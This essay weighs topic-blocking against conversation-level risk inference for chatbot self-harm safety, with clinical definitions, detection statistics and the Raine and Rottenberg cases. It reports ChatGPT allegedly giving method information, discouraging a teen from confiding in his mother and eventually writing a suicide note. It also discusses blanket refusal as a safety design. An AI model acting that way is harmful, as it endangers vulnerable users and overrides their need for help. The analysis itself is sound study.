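# Conversation-Level Risk Inference and Topic-Level Filtering for Self-Harm Safety

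## The two approaches and the claim under test

Self-harm safety is the effort to keep chatbots from contributing to suicide or self-injury, and to point people in danger toward help. OpenAI reported in 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The Australian Psychological Society puts that at 1.2 million people a week. Other users raise the subject because they are studying for a nursing exam, writing a novel, or worried about a son.

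Developers have two broad approaches to self-harm safety. With topic-level filtering, the chatbot refuses, blocks or redirects any exchange on a subject such as suicide, regardless of who is asking or why. With conversation-level risk inference, the chatbot estimates a user's present risk from the sequence of messages in one or more conversations and responds according to that estimate.

OpenAI started with something close to topic-level filtering. According to TIME, its July 2022 guidelines called for a refusal such as "I can't answer that" when self-harm came up, and in May 2024 the company replaced them with guidance that the assistant should not change the subject or quit the conversation. Meta has moved in the opposite direction for teenagers and steers them away from the subject.

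The claim under test is that safety *requires* blocking the topic of self-harm. Defenders of this claim must show more than that blocking prevents some harm, because a narrower rule might prevent just as much. Pointing out the drawbacks of blocking doesn't refute the claim either, since every alternative might be worse.

### Thoughts, intent and self-injury

The word "suicidal" covers several things that clinicians distinguish. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan or intent. *Definitions*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), defines it as "thinking about, considering, or planning suicide". A person with suicidal intent goes further and means to die as a result of their actions.

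The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard clinical instrument, grades suicidal ideation by the intent and planning that accompany it. In the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's guide for clinicians, *Suicide Risk Assessment and Care Planning*, the most severe level is active thoughts of killing oneself with an at least partly developed plan and some intent to carry it out. The next level down is active thoughts with some intent but no specific plan. Passive ideation, such as wishing not to exist, is less severe than either.

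*Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026), a study of how well software grades posts from an online crisis forum, describes how clinicians respond to different levels of risk. Passive ideation calls for direct engagement, a safety plan and a scheduled follow-up. Once a person is considering a method or has access to means, the standard of care is to evaluate them promptly. A recent or imminent attempt is an emergency. A chatbot that treats all of these alike will overreact to some people and underreact to others.

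Non-suicidal self-injury (NSSI) means deliberately hurting oneself without intending to die. The *Self-Directed Violence Classification System*, which the US Department of Veterans Affairs drew up with the CDC, lists seeking help and regulating a bad mood among the purposes that people thinking about NSSI may have. NSSI therefore differs from a suicide attempt in intent, which nobody can observe directly. The CDC definitions that the Indian Health Service reproduces include a category for deliberate self-injury where suicidal intent "is unclear on the available evidence". A chatbot needs such a category even more than officials who count injuries after the fact, because it has only a few typed lines to go on.

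### What a system can judge

A system can judge a message, a conversation, several conversations or a user. A message-level classifier scores one message without using the messages before it. A judgment about a user can draw on facts that appear in no message, such as the age a person gives at sign-up. OpenAI has ChatGPT take extra care over self-harm and suicide with people who give an age under 18.

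Krishnan and colleagues point out that two of the best-known research collections label a *user* from their posting history, while a commercial moderation service scores one message at a time. They also distinguish the harmfulness of content from the risk to its author, both of which are called "suicide content detection". A calm, factual page of dangerous detail is very harmful as content, but a reader can learn almost nothing from it about its author. Someone in serious danger may write "I can't do this any more", which is harmless to read.

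*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes a test that assesses each conversation as a whole. Clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns between chatbots and artificial users. The researchers set each artificial user's risk level (none, low, high or immediate) separately from its style of disclosure. This is the right design because a person at immediate risk who discloses little may never type a word that would trigger a topic filter.

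### How filtering and inference work

The simplest topic filter is a word list. Software compares each message with the list and acts on a match. It flags a history essay about Cleopatra's suicide but misses a user who writes that everyone would be better off without them.

A category classifier is a model that scores text for each kind of content. OpenAI's developer documentation describes one that outputs numbers between 0 and 1, where a higher number means more confidence that the text belongs in the category. Three of its categories concern self-harm: content that promotes, encourages or depicts it; statements by a speaker who is doing it or intends to; and content that encourages it or gives instructions for it. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026), an audit of such tools, explains that the model flags text when at least one category score crosses its threshold. The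 second category concerns the speaker more than the subject, so even an off-the-shelf filter does not sort text purely by topic. OpenAI also warns developers that the model can flag a refusal or other careful reply if it discusses harmful content.

In the third kind of filter, developers train the chatbot itself to decline, so there is no separate part to switch off. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes the traditional version as a binary decision to comply if the prompt is safe and refuse if it is unsafe. The paper shows how easily wording can change that decision. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material, then refused outright when asked more bluntly for the same information.

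A message-level classifier scores only the user's latest message. Risk inference estimates risk from all the user's messages in the conversation, usually together with the chatbot's replies, so the same message can get a different estimate in a different conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) justifies this approach on the grounds that a request that looks ordinary alone can mean something else after earlier signs of distress. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to use that context within a conversation. In rare high-risk cases, a separate model also passes short notes, which OpenAI calls safety summaries, to later conversations.

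Earlier messages can lower the risk estimate as well as raise it. If a user has spent an hour asking questions from a nursing syllabus, that is some reason to read their next question, about warning signs, as coursework, but a topic filter doesn't take the earlier questions into account.

### The rule in between

Some developers refuse only the dangerous details and permit the rest. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, takes this approach in its October 27, 2025 version. The assistant must not encourage or enable self-harm, and it declines to give methods. But in conversations about mental health it "should never change or quit the conversation". OpenAI's examples of violations include a reply in which the assistant says it is uncomfortable and suggests another subject.

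This rule looks at the reply. It needs no verdict on the topic and, in its pure form, no verdict on the user. Yuan and colleagues built a training method around the idea. They score each sample reply for helpfulness, *h*, and for safety, *s*, both between 0 and 1, and reward the model with the product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

To illustrate with made-up numbers, a reply that gives a user everything asked for, including the dangerous part, has an *h* of 1 and an *s* of 0, so its reward is 0. A curt refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A reply that withholds the dangerous part and helps with the rest might receive 0.7. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation of the refusal and a constructive alternative, so the model can still get a good reward when it must refuse. The paper's roughly 9,000 test prompts covered subjects such as wrongdoing,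 erotica, hate speech and private data. Self-harm is not among the subjects listed, so the good results are only weak evidence of how the method performs on it.

The middle rule is weak because the same detail can be trivial for one person and dangerous for another. OpenAI addresses this in the *Model Spec* by adding some risk inference. When context strongly suggests a credible risk, the assistant should respond as if the user had openly stated their intent. The example is a user who asks an everyday shopping question after mentioning a lost job and unpaid rent.

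### Detection and action

After a detector produces a finding, someone still has to decide how to respond. OpenAI tells developers to treat its moderation scores as "signals for your application's policy, not as an automatic blocking decision". California's law on companion chatbots, operative since January 2026, covers both detection and response. According to Krishnan and colleagues, it requires operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation and to refer users who express it to crisis services.

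Any finding can lead to any action:

| Action | On detecting the topic | On detecting stated intent | On estimating the user's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | Appears at any mention of suicide | Appears when a user writes of wanting to die | Appears after several messages that together suggest danger |
| Careful reply | Uses a gentle tone with everyone who raises the subject | Acknowledges the feeling and offers support | Checks in with a user who has stated nothing |
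| Partial refusal | Withholds dangerous details from everyone | Withholds more once a user states intent | Withholds an ordinary fact that earlier messages make worrying |
| Full refusal | Ends every exchange on the subject | Ends the exchange once a user states intent | Ends it once the estimate passes a threshold |
| Alert to a person | Notifies a parent or school at a keyword | Notifies after an explicit statement | Notifies after signs build up over days |

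ChatGPT's 2022 guideline, a full refusal, belongs in the first column. By August 2025 OpenAI was combining approaches from several cells. *Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training ChatGPT to acknowledge a user's feelings, withhold self-harm instructions and refer anyone who expresses suicidal intent to a helpline. Classifiers also checked the replies and blocked those that broke the rules. OpenAI sent conversations about harming *others* to human reviewers, who could involve the police, but it did not refer self-harm cases to law enforcement, citing privacy. Later that year OpenAI (2025) told parents that it might notify them in rare cases, when its system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm in a teenager, which is an approach from the bottom row.

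Disputes about chatbots and suicide often confuse how a system detects risk with what it does in response. A parent who says the chatbot missed a cry for help is complaining about detection. A user who is furious at being cut off mid-sentence is complaining about the action, and might not have minded if the same word list had triggered a banner instead. In its August post, OpenAI admits to failures of both kinds. Its classifier sometimes underestimated the severity of content that it should have blocked. ChatGPT could also fail to keep acting on a risk it had detected. In long exchanges, it could point to a hotline at the first mention of intent, then many messages later give an answer that broke the rules.

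### The case for blocking

Laid out in steps, the argument for topic-level filtering goes like this:

1. Talking about suicide or self-harm with a chatbot is risky.
2. The chatbot cannot tell safe users from users in danger.
3. A refusal costs little.
4. So the chatbot should refuse the topic to everyone.

The parents in the Raine lawsuit against OpenAI argue for a "bright-line rule" of this sort in their *First Amended Complaint*. They say the company's talk of safeguards fading in long conversations is a distraction.

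The argument depends mostly on the third premise, that a refusal does no harm. If that were true, even a one-in-a-million chance of danger would justify refusing, and it would hardly matter how well the system could tell users apart. But if a refusal does some harm, mainly to people in danger who reached out and were turned away, then the second premise also counts against refusing, because a system that cannot identify these people cannot spare them the refusal.

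The first premise is ambiguous. Talk might be risky because the chatbot gives out dangerous details, a risk the middle rule already addresses. It might be risky because the chatbot agrees with a despairing user and feeds the despair, in which case the fault is in the replies, and better replies are one remedy. Or the subject might be harmful however well the chatbot handles it. Only this last reading supports blocking the topic as such, though someone who thinks developers cannot make the replies reliable enough will also support a block. I think unreliable replies are the better argument for blocking, and that argument depends on how chatbots actually behave.

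### The case for inference

The rival argument has the same shape:

1. Risk lies in the user's present state and not in the subject.
2. The trajectory, meaning how the user's messages and the chatbot's replies change over the conversation, reveals that state.
3. The estimate is accurate enough for the action that follows from it.
4. So the chatbot should respond to the estimated risk and leave the topic open.

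Morrin and four co-authors (2026) state the first premise clearly in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint in *JMIR Mental Health*. They note that clinicians and news reports describe a minority of users who drift over days or weeks toward delusions or a suicidal crisis. The risk builds across the dialogue, often with no single tipping point. The user can sleep less, withdraw from other people and return to the chatbot compulsively while the chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe. Yet most safety tests grade a final reply after one or a few turns. Morrin and colleagues want testers to follow the whole dialogue and record when risk first appears, how it builds, and whether the chatbot's safety responses come early and persist.

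Morrin also disputes the idea that refusal does little harm, comparing an abrupt stop to a psychotherapist who walks out when the conversation gets difficult. The evidence comes from other fields. Therapy that ends too early is associated with poorer outcomes, and an unplanned disconnection from a crisis line can interrupt de-escalation. Morrin concedes that none of this proves any particular chatbot rule harmful.

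So far this supports the rival argument, but Morrin leans against its second premise: "We cannot reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript." Users in very different states can write similar things, and the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. Morrin proposes testing chatbots by their trajectories, and the viewpoint gives reasons to doubt the further step of diagnosing users by theirs. The rival argument treats the trajectory as evidence of a state the user is already in, whereas in Morrin's account the dialogue can also help bring that state about. The chatbot's replies would then need watching as closely as the user's messages.

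Both arguments can fail, even though their second premises contradict each other. It may be that refusals do real harm and that a conversation's trajectory reveals too little about the user's risk. A developer who believed both could still withhold dangerous details from everyone and offer a helpline and a decent reply to everyone who raises the subject, without estimating anyone's risk. A poor record for risk inference is therefore not, by itself, a reason to block the topic.

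### Measuring accuracy

Evaluating the rival argument's third premise requires numbers. In a hypothetical example, a detector screens 10,000 users, 15 of whom are in danger. The base rate, meaning the share of users in danger before any testing, is therefore 0.15%. This matches the weekly share of OpenAI users with explicit indicators, though such indicators are not a clinical finding of danger.

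| | In danger | Not in danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 100 | 112 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 9,885 | 9,888 |
| Total | 15 | 9,985 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the detector flags (12 of 15, or 80%). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag (9,885 of 9,985, or 99%). Despite these high figures, the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged users who are true cases, is only about 11% (12 of 112). Accuracy, the share of all users whom the detector sorts correctly, is useless at this base rate because a detector that flagged nobody would be 99.85% accurate.

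Whether 11% is good enough depends on which action in the earlier table is taken. If the action is a banner, 100 people see a helpline number they did not need. If it is a phone call to the family, 100 families get a frightening and unnecessary call. Krishnan and colleagues warn that overreaction can lead to an unwarranted involuntary evaluation or the loss of a place where the person felt safe to speak, either of which can discourage people from seeking help later. Underreaction can miss the short period in which quick help saves a life.

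Studies of classifiers often report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines PPV with sensitivity. It equals twice the number of correctly flagged cases, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false alarms and the misses. Here F1 is 24 ÷ (24 + 100 + 3), or 0.19. If the same detector, with the same sensitivity and specificity, were tested on a sample in which half the people are in danger, its F1 would be 0.88.

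An F1 score means little unless the reader knows who was in the sample. In the study by Krishnan and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.860, but this measures only how well it separated posts in the two more severe of four levels from those in the two milder ones. All 516 posts came from a crisis forum, and about 65% belonged to the two more severe levels. When F1 was calculated separately for each of the four levels and then averaged, the service scored 0.395. The researchers chose posts partly to fill out the levels that were short of examples, and they warn against using their proportions to predict how many alerts a deployed system would raise.

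### What "better" could mean

Preventing deaths is the most important outcome and the hardest to measure. Suicides are rare and have many causes, and a company seldom learns what happened to a user who stopped writing. Harmful replies are much easier to count, because testers can pose as users and grade the replies they get. Counting missed cases requires knowing which users were in danger. A company can easily log how many people were turned away, but that number includes students and novelists as well as people who needed to talk.

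These goals conflict. A chatbot that refused every exchange on suicide would give almost no harmful replies, but it would turn away everyone who raised the subject. Whether it saved lives would depend on what those people did next, which transcripts don't record. Morrin proposes asking users after a conversation about their state of mind and their urge to continue, then checking later on their sleep and behaviour. Morrin also proposes inviting users to donate transcripts, which researchers could link, with consent, to health records of admissions and self-harm.

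## What individual deaths show about detection and blocking

The public usually learns what happened to a chatbot user only after a death, when the family finds the chat logs. Two families have made enough of those logs public for outsiders to ask whether the failure was in detecting the risk or in acting on it.

### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Most of what the public knows about his chats comes from the parents' *First Amended Complaint* of October 2025, which gives one side's account and quotes passages that their lawyers chose. By that account, Adam first told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in December 2024, reported four attempts in March and April, and wrote that he wanted someone to find out and stop him. The parents allege that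 ChatGPT gave him information about methods, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a suicide note.

They also report that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. The paragraphs with these scores include no explanation of how the lawyers obtained them. Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. ChatGPT's count may include helpline messages, since the US crisis line is called the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline.

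The best-known figures come from the plaintiffs' press release, *News Alert* (2025). It reports that the share of Adam's chats containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% in January to 11% in March and 17% in April, while his use grew from a few dozen chats a day to 300. These figures are hard to reconcile with the number of flags. The release gives 200 chats a day for March, and 11% of that is 22 a day, or nearly 700 in the month, well above the 377 flags for the whole period. Perhaps "self-harm language", which the release does not define, covers more than the software flags, or perhaps the daily totals are peaks. Both sets of figures rise steeply, and that trend is safer to rely on than the exact numbers.

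In November 2025, OpenAI said in court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also said that his death was "not caused by ChatGPT" and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it.

| Claim | Who makes it | Where it stands |
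|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages | Parents | Alleged |
| Self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17% of chats | Parents | Alleged, without a definition |
| ChatGPT directed Adam to help over 100 times | OpenAI | The parents agree that it sometimes did, but say it often gave no warning |
| His suicidal thoughts predated ChatGPT | OpenAI | The parents' own filing quotes him writing this |
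| Safeguards can weaken in long exchanges | OpenAI | Conceded, though the parents dispute that this is the main problem |
| ChatGPT bears responsibility for his death | Parents | OpenAI denies it |

Earlier suicidal thoughts aren't enough to resolve the question in the last row, because suicide has many causes and bad replies can still harm a person who was already vulnerable.

No published finding of fact has resolved these disputes. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that in January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raine case. By December 1, 2026, there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026),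 published the same day, describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

### Did OpenAI abandon a refusal rule?

The parents base their argument about blocking on OpenAI's move away from refusal in May 2024. They say the company had ChatGPT refuse any discussion of self-harm until then, and that it loosened the rule that month and again in February 2025, both times to keep users engaged. Their *News Alert* says this changes the legal theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct.

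The 2022 guideline is narrower than that. As the *First Amended Complaint* quotes it, the refusal applied to questions that "request certain kinds of inappropriate content", including content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". A novelist's request might fall under "depicts". A person who writes that they feel suicidal isn't requesting such content, so the quoted words don't clearly require ChatGPT to turn that person away. OpenAI also gives a different chronology. In its August 2025 post, it says that since early 2023 it had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and "shift into supportive, empathic language". If so, ChatGPT had stopped giving flat refusals to people in distress more than a year before the May 2024 change.

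The parents quote that change accurately but reverse its priorities. OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), the first draft of the Model Spec, says that the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation" on mental health. It lists this as a default, which developers and users can override. The ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm is a rule, which they cannot override, and the default refers back to it. The parents' press release calls staying engaged the "primary directive" and the ban a secondary one. OpenAI also wrote that it had "not yet used" the document in its current form, although it had based parts of it on earlier training guidance. It is therefore unclear how far the new wording shaped the model that Adam used.

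As the parents say, the February 2025 revision left self-harm off the list headed "disallowed content", but it gave self-harm its own heading, with the same ban at the highest level of authority, and listed providing methods as a violation (OpenAI, 2025). The instruction never to quit the conversation had a lower level of authority. Nothing in this text supports the press release's claim that ChatGPT could now help so long as death was not imminent. The timing is also weak evidence that the revisions affected Adam's case. His use grew after February, but his flagged messages had been rising since December. He started using ChatGPT months after the May 2024 change, so his case can't be used to compare ChatGPT's behavior before and after it.

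The parents have stronger support for their claim that OpenAI chose to keep these conversations going. Both versions of the Model Spec, like the later one, count changing the subject as a bad reply to a suicidal user. The motive is in dispute. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that, before the lawsuit, a member of OpenAI's safety team explained the choice to the New York Times by saying that users find it jarring when the chatbot cuts them off. The two instructions that the parents call contradictory are not strictly so, because an assistant can decline a request and go on talking, as it does in both documents' examples of good replies. But a chatbot may not be able to keep doing this for months.

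The parents' proposed remedies include both blocking the topic and acting on risk inferred from the whole conversation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a 'dark and hopeless place'*, their original suit asked OpenAI to end conversations automatically when suicide or self-harm *methods* come up, and to verify ages and require parental consent for minors. The *First Amended Complaint* goes further and faults OpenAI for not restoring a ban on engaging with users about self-harm. Elsewhere in the same filing, the parents argue for drastic action based on conversation-level risk inference, saying that any reasonable system would have recognized the accumulated evidence of Adam's intent, alerted the authorities and ended the discussion.

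### What the systems would have seen

A topic filter would have fired in December 2024, when Adam first wrote about suicide, and hundreds of times after that. It would have found little to match earlier that autumn, when he wrote that he felt no happiness and saw life as meaningless. The problem is clearer in a newer lawsuit in the coordinated proceeding, which concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. His father told KQED that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of Mathias's sessions with ChatGPT. If such philosophical talk was part of the danger, as his father believes, a list of suicide words would have missed it.

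By the parents' account, a message-level classifier also detected the risk in Adam's case. Even with the threshold at 90% confidence, it would have flagged 23 messages, and one flag is enough to bring a user to someone's attention. But the parents say it scored the last image he uploaded, which showed preparations for suicide, at 0% for self-harm, even though months of earlier messages made the image's meaning plain.

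A trajectory-based system would have had the most evidence to work with. Weekly flags had risen about eightfold, he was averaging 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT by March, his sessions often ran past 2 a.m., and he had repeatedly reported attempts and named a date. The parents allege that OpenAI could already run this kind of analysis and chose not to. That is doubtful, because in August 2025 OpenAI was still "researching ways to ensure robust behavior across multiple conversations", and the safety summaries that carry warnings from one conversation to the next came later.

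Still, evidence from both sides points to how the system responded as the main failure. ChatGPT could hardly have directed Adam to help more than 100 times if nothing in the system had registered a problem. In the last exchange, according to the *First Amended Complaint*, ChatGPT told him it knew what he was asking, though the classifier had scored the image at zero. ChatGPT suggested help and continued the conversation, and its response never became stronger as the risk grew. The parents point out that the same product automatically refused requests for copyrighted text, so OpenAI knew how to build a hard stop.

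OpenAI's explanation, in an August 2025 post published the day the parents sued, is that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long exchanges. The parents treat this as an admission that the company knew of the flaw. They add that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on a single-prompt test about self-harm instructions but 73.5% on a later test with multi-turn dialogues. Experiments with long conversations can examine this kind of result properly. The parents also say that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange. If that is right, conversation length can't be the whole explanation.

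Blocking could degrade in the same way if it relies on a trained refusal, which is part of the model's safety training. A separate program that ends the conversation would not degrade this way, but it could equally well enforce a narrower rule, such as a ban on discussing methods.

### Sophie Rottenberg

The second case, which involves no lawsuit, is that of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, later shared nearly 1,800 pages of her daughter's ChatGPT log with NPR. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Rottenberg was living with her parents, one of them a psychologist who studies depression, and was seeing a therapist. None of them knew that she was suicidal, but she had told ChatGPT, which she had instructed to act as a therapist called Harry.

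Most of the log is about ordinary things such as recipes, cover letters and names for a puppy. When Reiley's daughter disclosed suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT praised her courage and gave her a six-step list that included professional help, a safety plan and the 988 number. Reiley thinks her daughter found the advice easy to ignore because there was so much of it. ChatGPT twice refused to write a suicide note for the daughter but later wrote one.

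NPR's story doesn't include moderation scores, so we have to infer what a detector would have picked up. A topic filter or a message-level classifier could have used her disclosure and her requests for a note, and ChatGPT's replies show that it recognized both. A trajectory-based system could also have treated the last request as more alarming than the first, because she had come back to it. ChatGPT became more compliant when it should have become more careful. As in the Raine case, the main failure was in acting on the risk after it had been recognized.

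Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, said that ChatGPT was responding to Rottenberg's requests and not necessarily to her state of mind. Whiteside would have asked about the suicidal thoughts first: what they had been like that day, when they began, and what had happened just before. She would also have asked why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist. By Reiley's account, ChatGPT never made a risk assessment. A system that infers risk only by watching for signs has less to work with than a clinician who can ask, and a chatbot that refuses the topic can't ask either.

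Reiley's argument for blocking implies that even a kind and accurate chatbot reply can do harm by taking the place of a conversation with a person. She believes that without ChatGPT, more of her daughter's distress would have spilled over to her parents, her best friend or her therapist, "and she might be alive today." This is a serious argument, and it is consistent with the log. But the log is also consistent with another explanation, in which shame kept Rottenberg from telling anyone and a refusal would have left her with nobody at all. Whiteside saw that shame in the log, and Reiley recognizes it too.

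### What cases chosen for their outcome leave out

The public knows about these conversations because the users died, so the cases are useless for estimating how often chatbots do harm. Each week, a million or more people have chats that show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them surely stay up late, write more each month and return to the subject repeatedly, and are alive a year later. Nobody publishes their logs, and without them it is impossible to tell whether the warning pattern in Adam's messages is rare or common.

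Deaths are also missing from the record. The *First Amended Complaint* quotes an estimate by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that about 1,500 people a week "probably talked about" suicide with ChatGPT and still died. Even if that guess is ten times too high, the 33 lawsuits cover a tiny share of these deaths. The share is also unrepresentative, because families are more likely to sue when the log contains something appalling.

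This selection is especially misleading about blocking. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a million people in distress use a chatbot that talks about suicide, another million use one that refuses, and 100 people die in each group. Families in the first group may find months of transcripts, some with terrible replies, while families in the second find a one-line refusal, if anything. Reporters and lawyers will hear about the first group, and blocking will look as if it saved lives. The public record would look much the same if 50 or 200 people had died in the second group.

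We also can't tell from a single case what a refusal would have changed. If ChatGPT had refused to answer Adam in December, he might have gone to his mother, to another website or to nobody. A block would have prevented the replies that his parents quote, but so would OpenAI's published ban on enabling self-harm, if ChatGPT had followed it. His parents assume that ChatGPT would have followed a blocking rule, although it did not follow the existing one.

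## What probability theory says about topics, trajectories and false alarms

A warning sign is evidence of danger only if users in danger show it more often than other users do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, uses the ratio of those two rates to calculate how much the sign raises the probability of danger. The chat logs of people who died can't supply that ratio because they don't show how common the sign is among safe users.

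### What a second signal adds

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), so a 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, give the rule for medical tests in this form:

odds after the signal = likelihood ratio × odds before the signal

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a signal appears in true cases than in non-cases.

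At the 0.15% base rate taken earlier from OpenAI's figures, 1,500 of a million users are in danger. If 40% of them and 2% of the other users send a certain kind of message (both percentages are made up), the likelihood ratio is 20. Such a message raises the odds that its sender is in danger from about 0.0015 to 0.03, which is a probability of 2.9%.

The evidence a second signal adds depends on how closely it is tied to the first. Suppose 50% of users in danger and 10% of other users send the second signal, whether or not they sent the first. The signals are then independent within each group, the second has a likelihood ratio of 5, and the probability of danger rises to 13%. Now suppose the second message mostly rewords the first, so that among users who sent the first, 90% of those in danger and 60% of the others also send the second. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5, and the probability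 rises to 4.3%.

| Evidence so far | Users in danger | Other users | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500 | 998,500 | 0.15% |
| First signal | 600 | 19,970 | 2.9% |
| First signal and an independent one | 300 | 1,997 | 13% |
| First signal and a near-repeat | 540 | 11,982 | 4.3% |

If the earlier messages look like nursing coursework, and such messages are one-tenth as common among users in danger as among other users, their likelihood ratio is 0.1 and the probability that the user is in danger falls from 2.9% back to 0.3%.

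Software that ignores the overlap between messages can greatly overestimate danger. Suppose a user makes the same complaint in five different wordings, each with a ratio of 5 on its own. Multiplying all five ratios gives an 82% chance of danger. If the last four wordings add no new information, the correct figure is 0.75%. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) gives the correct procedure, which is to calculate each ratio given everything that came before.

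Overlap of this kind is probably common. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for worrying chatbot behaviors, such as claiming to have emotions, in 705 conversations from a study of delusion-linked chats. After a reply showed one of these behaviors, the next reply showed it 3.6 to 7.3 times as often as the average reply did. These figures cover the chatbot's replies, not the users' messages, and some of the clustering may come from conversations that were bad throughout, which would be compatible with independence within each group. Still, a developer who multiplies ratios without checking for overlap takes a big risk.

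### False alarms at a chatbot's scale

Rosen (1954), in *Detection of Suicidal Patients*, pointed out that the rarity of suicide limits how well it can be predicted, and that the same limit applies to any infrequent event. At a chatbot's scale, this limit affects very large numbers of people. If the true cases are the 0.15% of 800 million weekly users with explicit signs, there are 1.2 million of them. A detector with 90% sensitivity would find 1.08 million and miss 120,000.

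| Assumed specificity | True cases flagged | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.08 million | 7.99 million | 12% |
| 99.9% | 1.08 million | 0.80 million | 57% |

The sensitivity and both specificities are assumptions. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes research on real-time suicide-risk detection in deployed consumer chatbots as "virtually nonexistent", so no better figures are available. In the table, the detector is wrong about most of the people it flags at 99% specificity, but raising specificity to 99.9% makes it right about most of them.

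OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which compares its task to testing for a rare disease and accepts some false positives in order to find enough true cases. The problem also affects the 0.15% figure, because a detector that wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 would produce a rate of 0.1% in a population with no cases.

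Fanshawe and Fazel (2021), in *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, calculate that with a base rate of 1%, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of 11 to raise the probability to 10% and a ratio of 99 to raise it to 50%. They note that researchers rarely observe ratios that large. With a base rate of 0.15%, the required ratios are 74 and 666. The detector with 99.9% specificity has a ratio of 900 (0.90 ÷ 0.001). A ratio that high would be implausible for predicting later suicide, the task Fanshawe and Fazel have in mind, but it is less implausible for recognizing explicit signs already in the text.

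In tests, running risk scores can raise many false alarms. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports results for several conversation-level detectors, none specific to self-harm, on about 1,000 ordinary chats. With thresholds set to catch 90% of the bad conversations in a benchmark, the detectors falsely flagged between 0% and 20% of the ordinary chats. One detector flagged all of them when it used a threshold set on a different dataset. If 20% of safe users in the example above got a false alarm, that would be 160 million people a week.

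Even the 0% result on 1,000 ordinary chats can't rule out 2.4 million false alarms a week. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.3% would produce that many, yet it would have about a 5% chance of raising none in the test.

### Scoring every message

So far, each user has had one verdict a week. A message-level classifier makes a new decision with every message, and each decision is another chance to be wrong. If its specificity is 99.9% per message and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of 100 harmless messages is:

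1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

With 99% specificity, the figure is 63%. People who write the most are the most likely to get a false alarm, whatever they write about. Repeated scoring increases false alarms, but it also gives the classifier more chances to catch a user who really is in danger.

In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent. A classifier that misclassifies one page of a crime novel will probably misclassify the next, which concentrates the errors in fewer conversations. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per message, the share of harmless 100-message conversations with at least one false alarm could be anywhere from 0.1%, if every message in the affected conversations is flagged, to 10%, if no conversation gets more than one flag. Clustering therefore reduces the number of people affected, but those people, such as the novelist, are flagged more often.

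The base rate is lower for messages than for users. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent, a third of the share of users with explicit signs. If a classifier had 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity per message, about 4% of the messages it flagged would contain such signs.

### Pooling the evidence into one score

A developer can avoid this inflation by keeping one running score for the whole conversation. The score starts at 1, and each new message multiplies it by that message's likelihood ratio, given the messages before it. The chatbot flags the conversation only if the score passes a high threshold.

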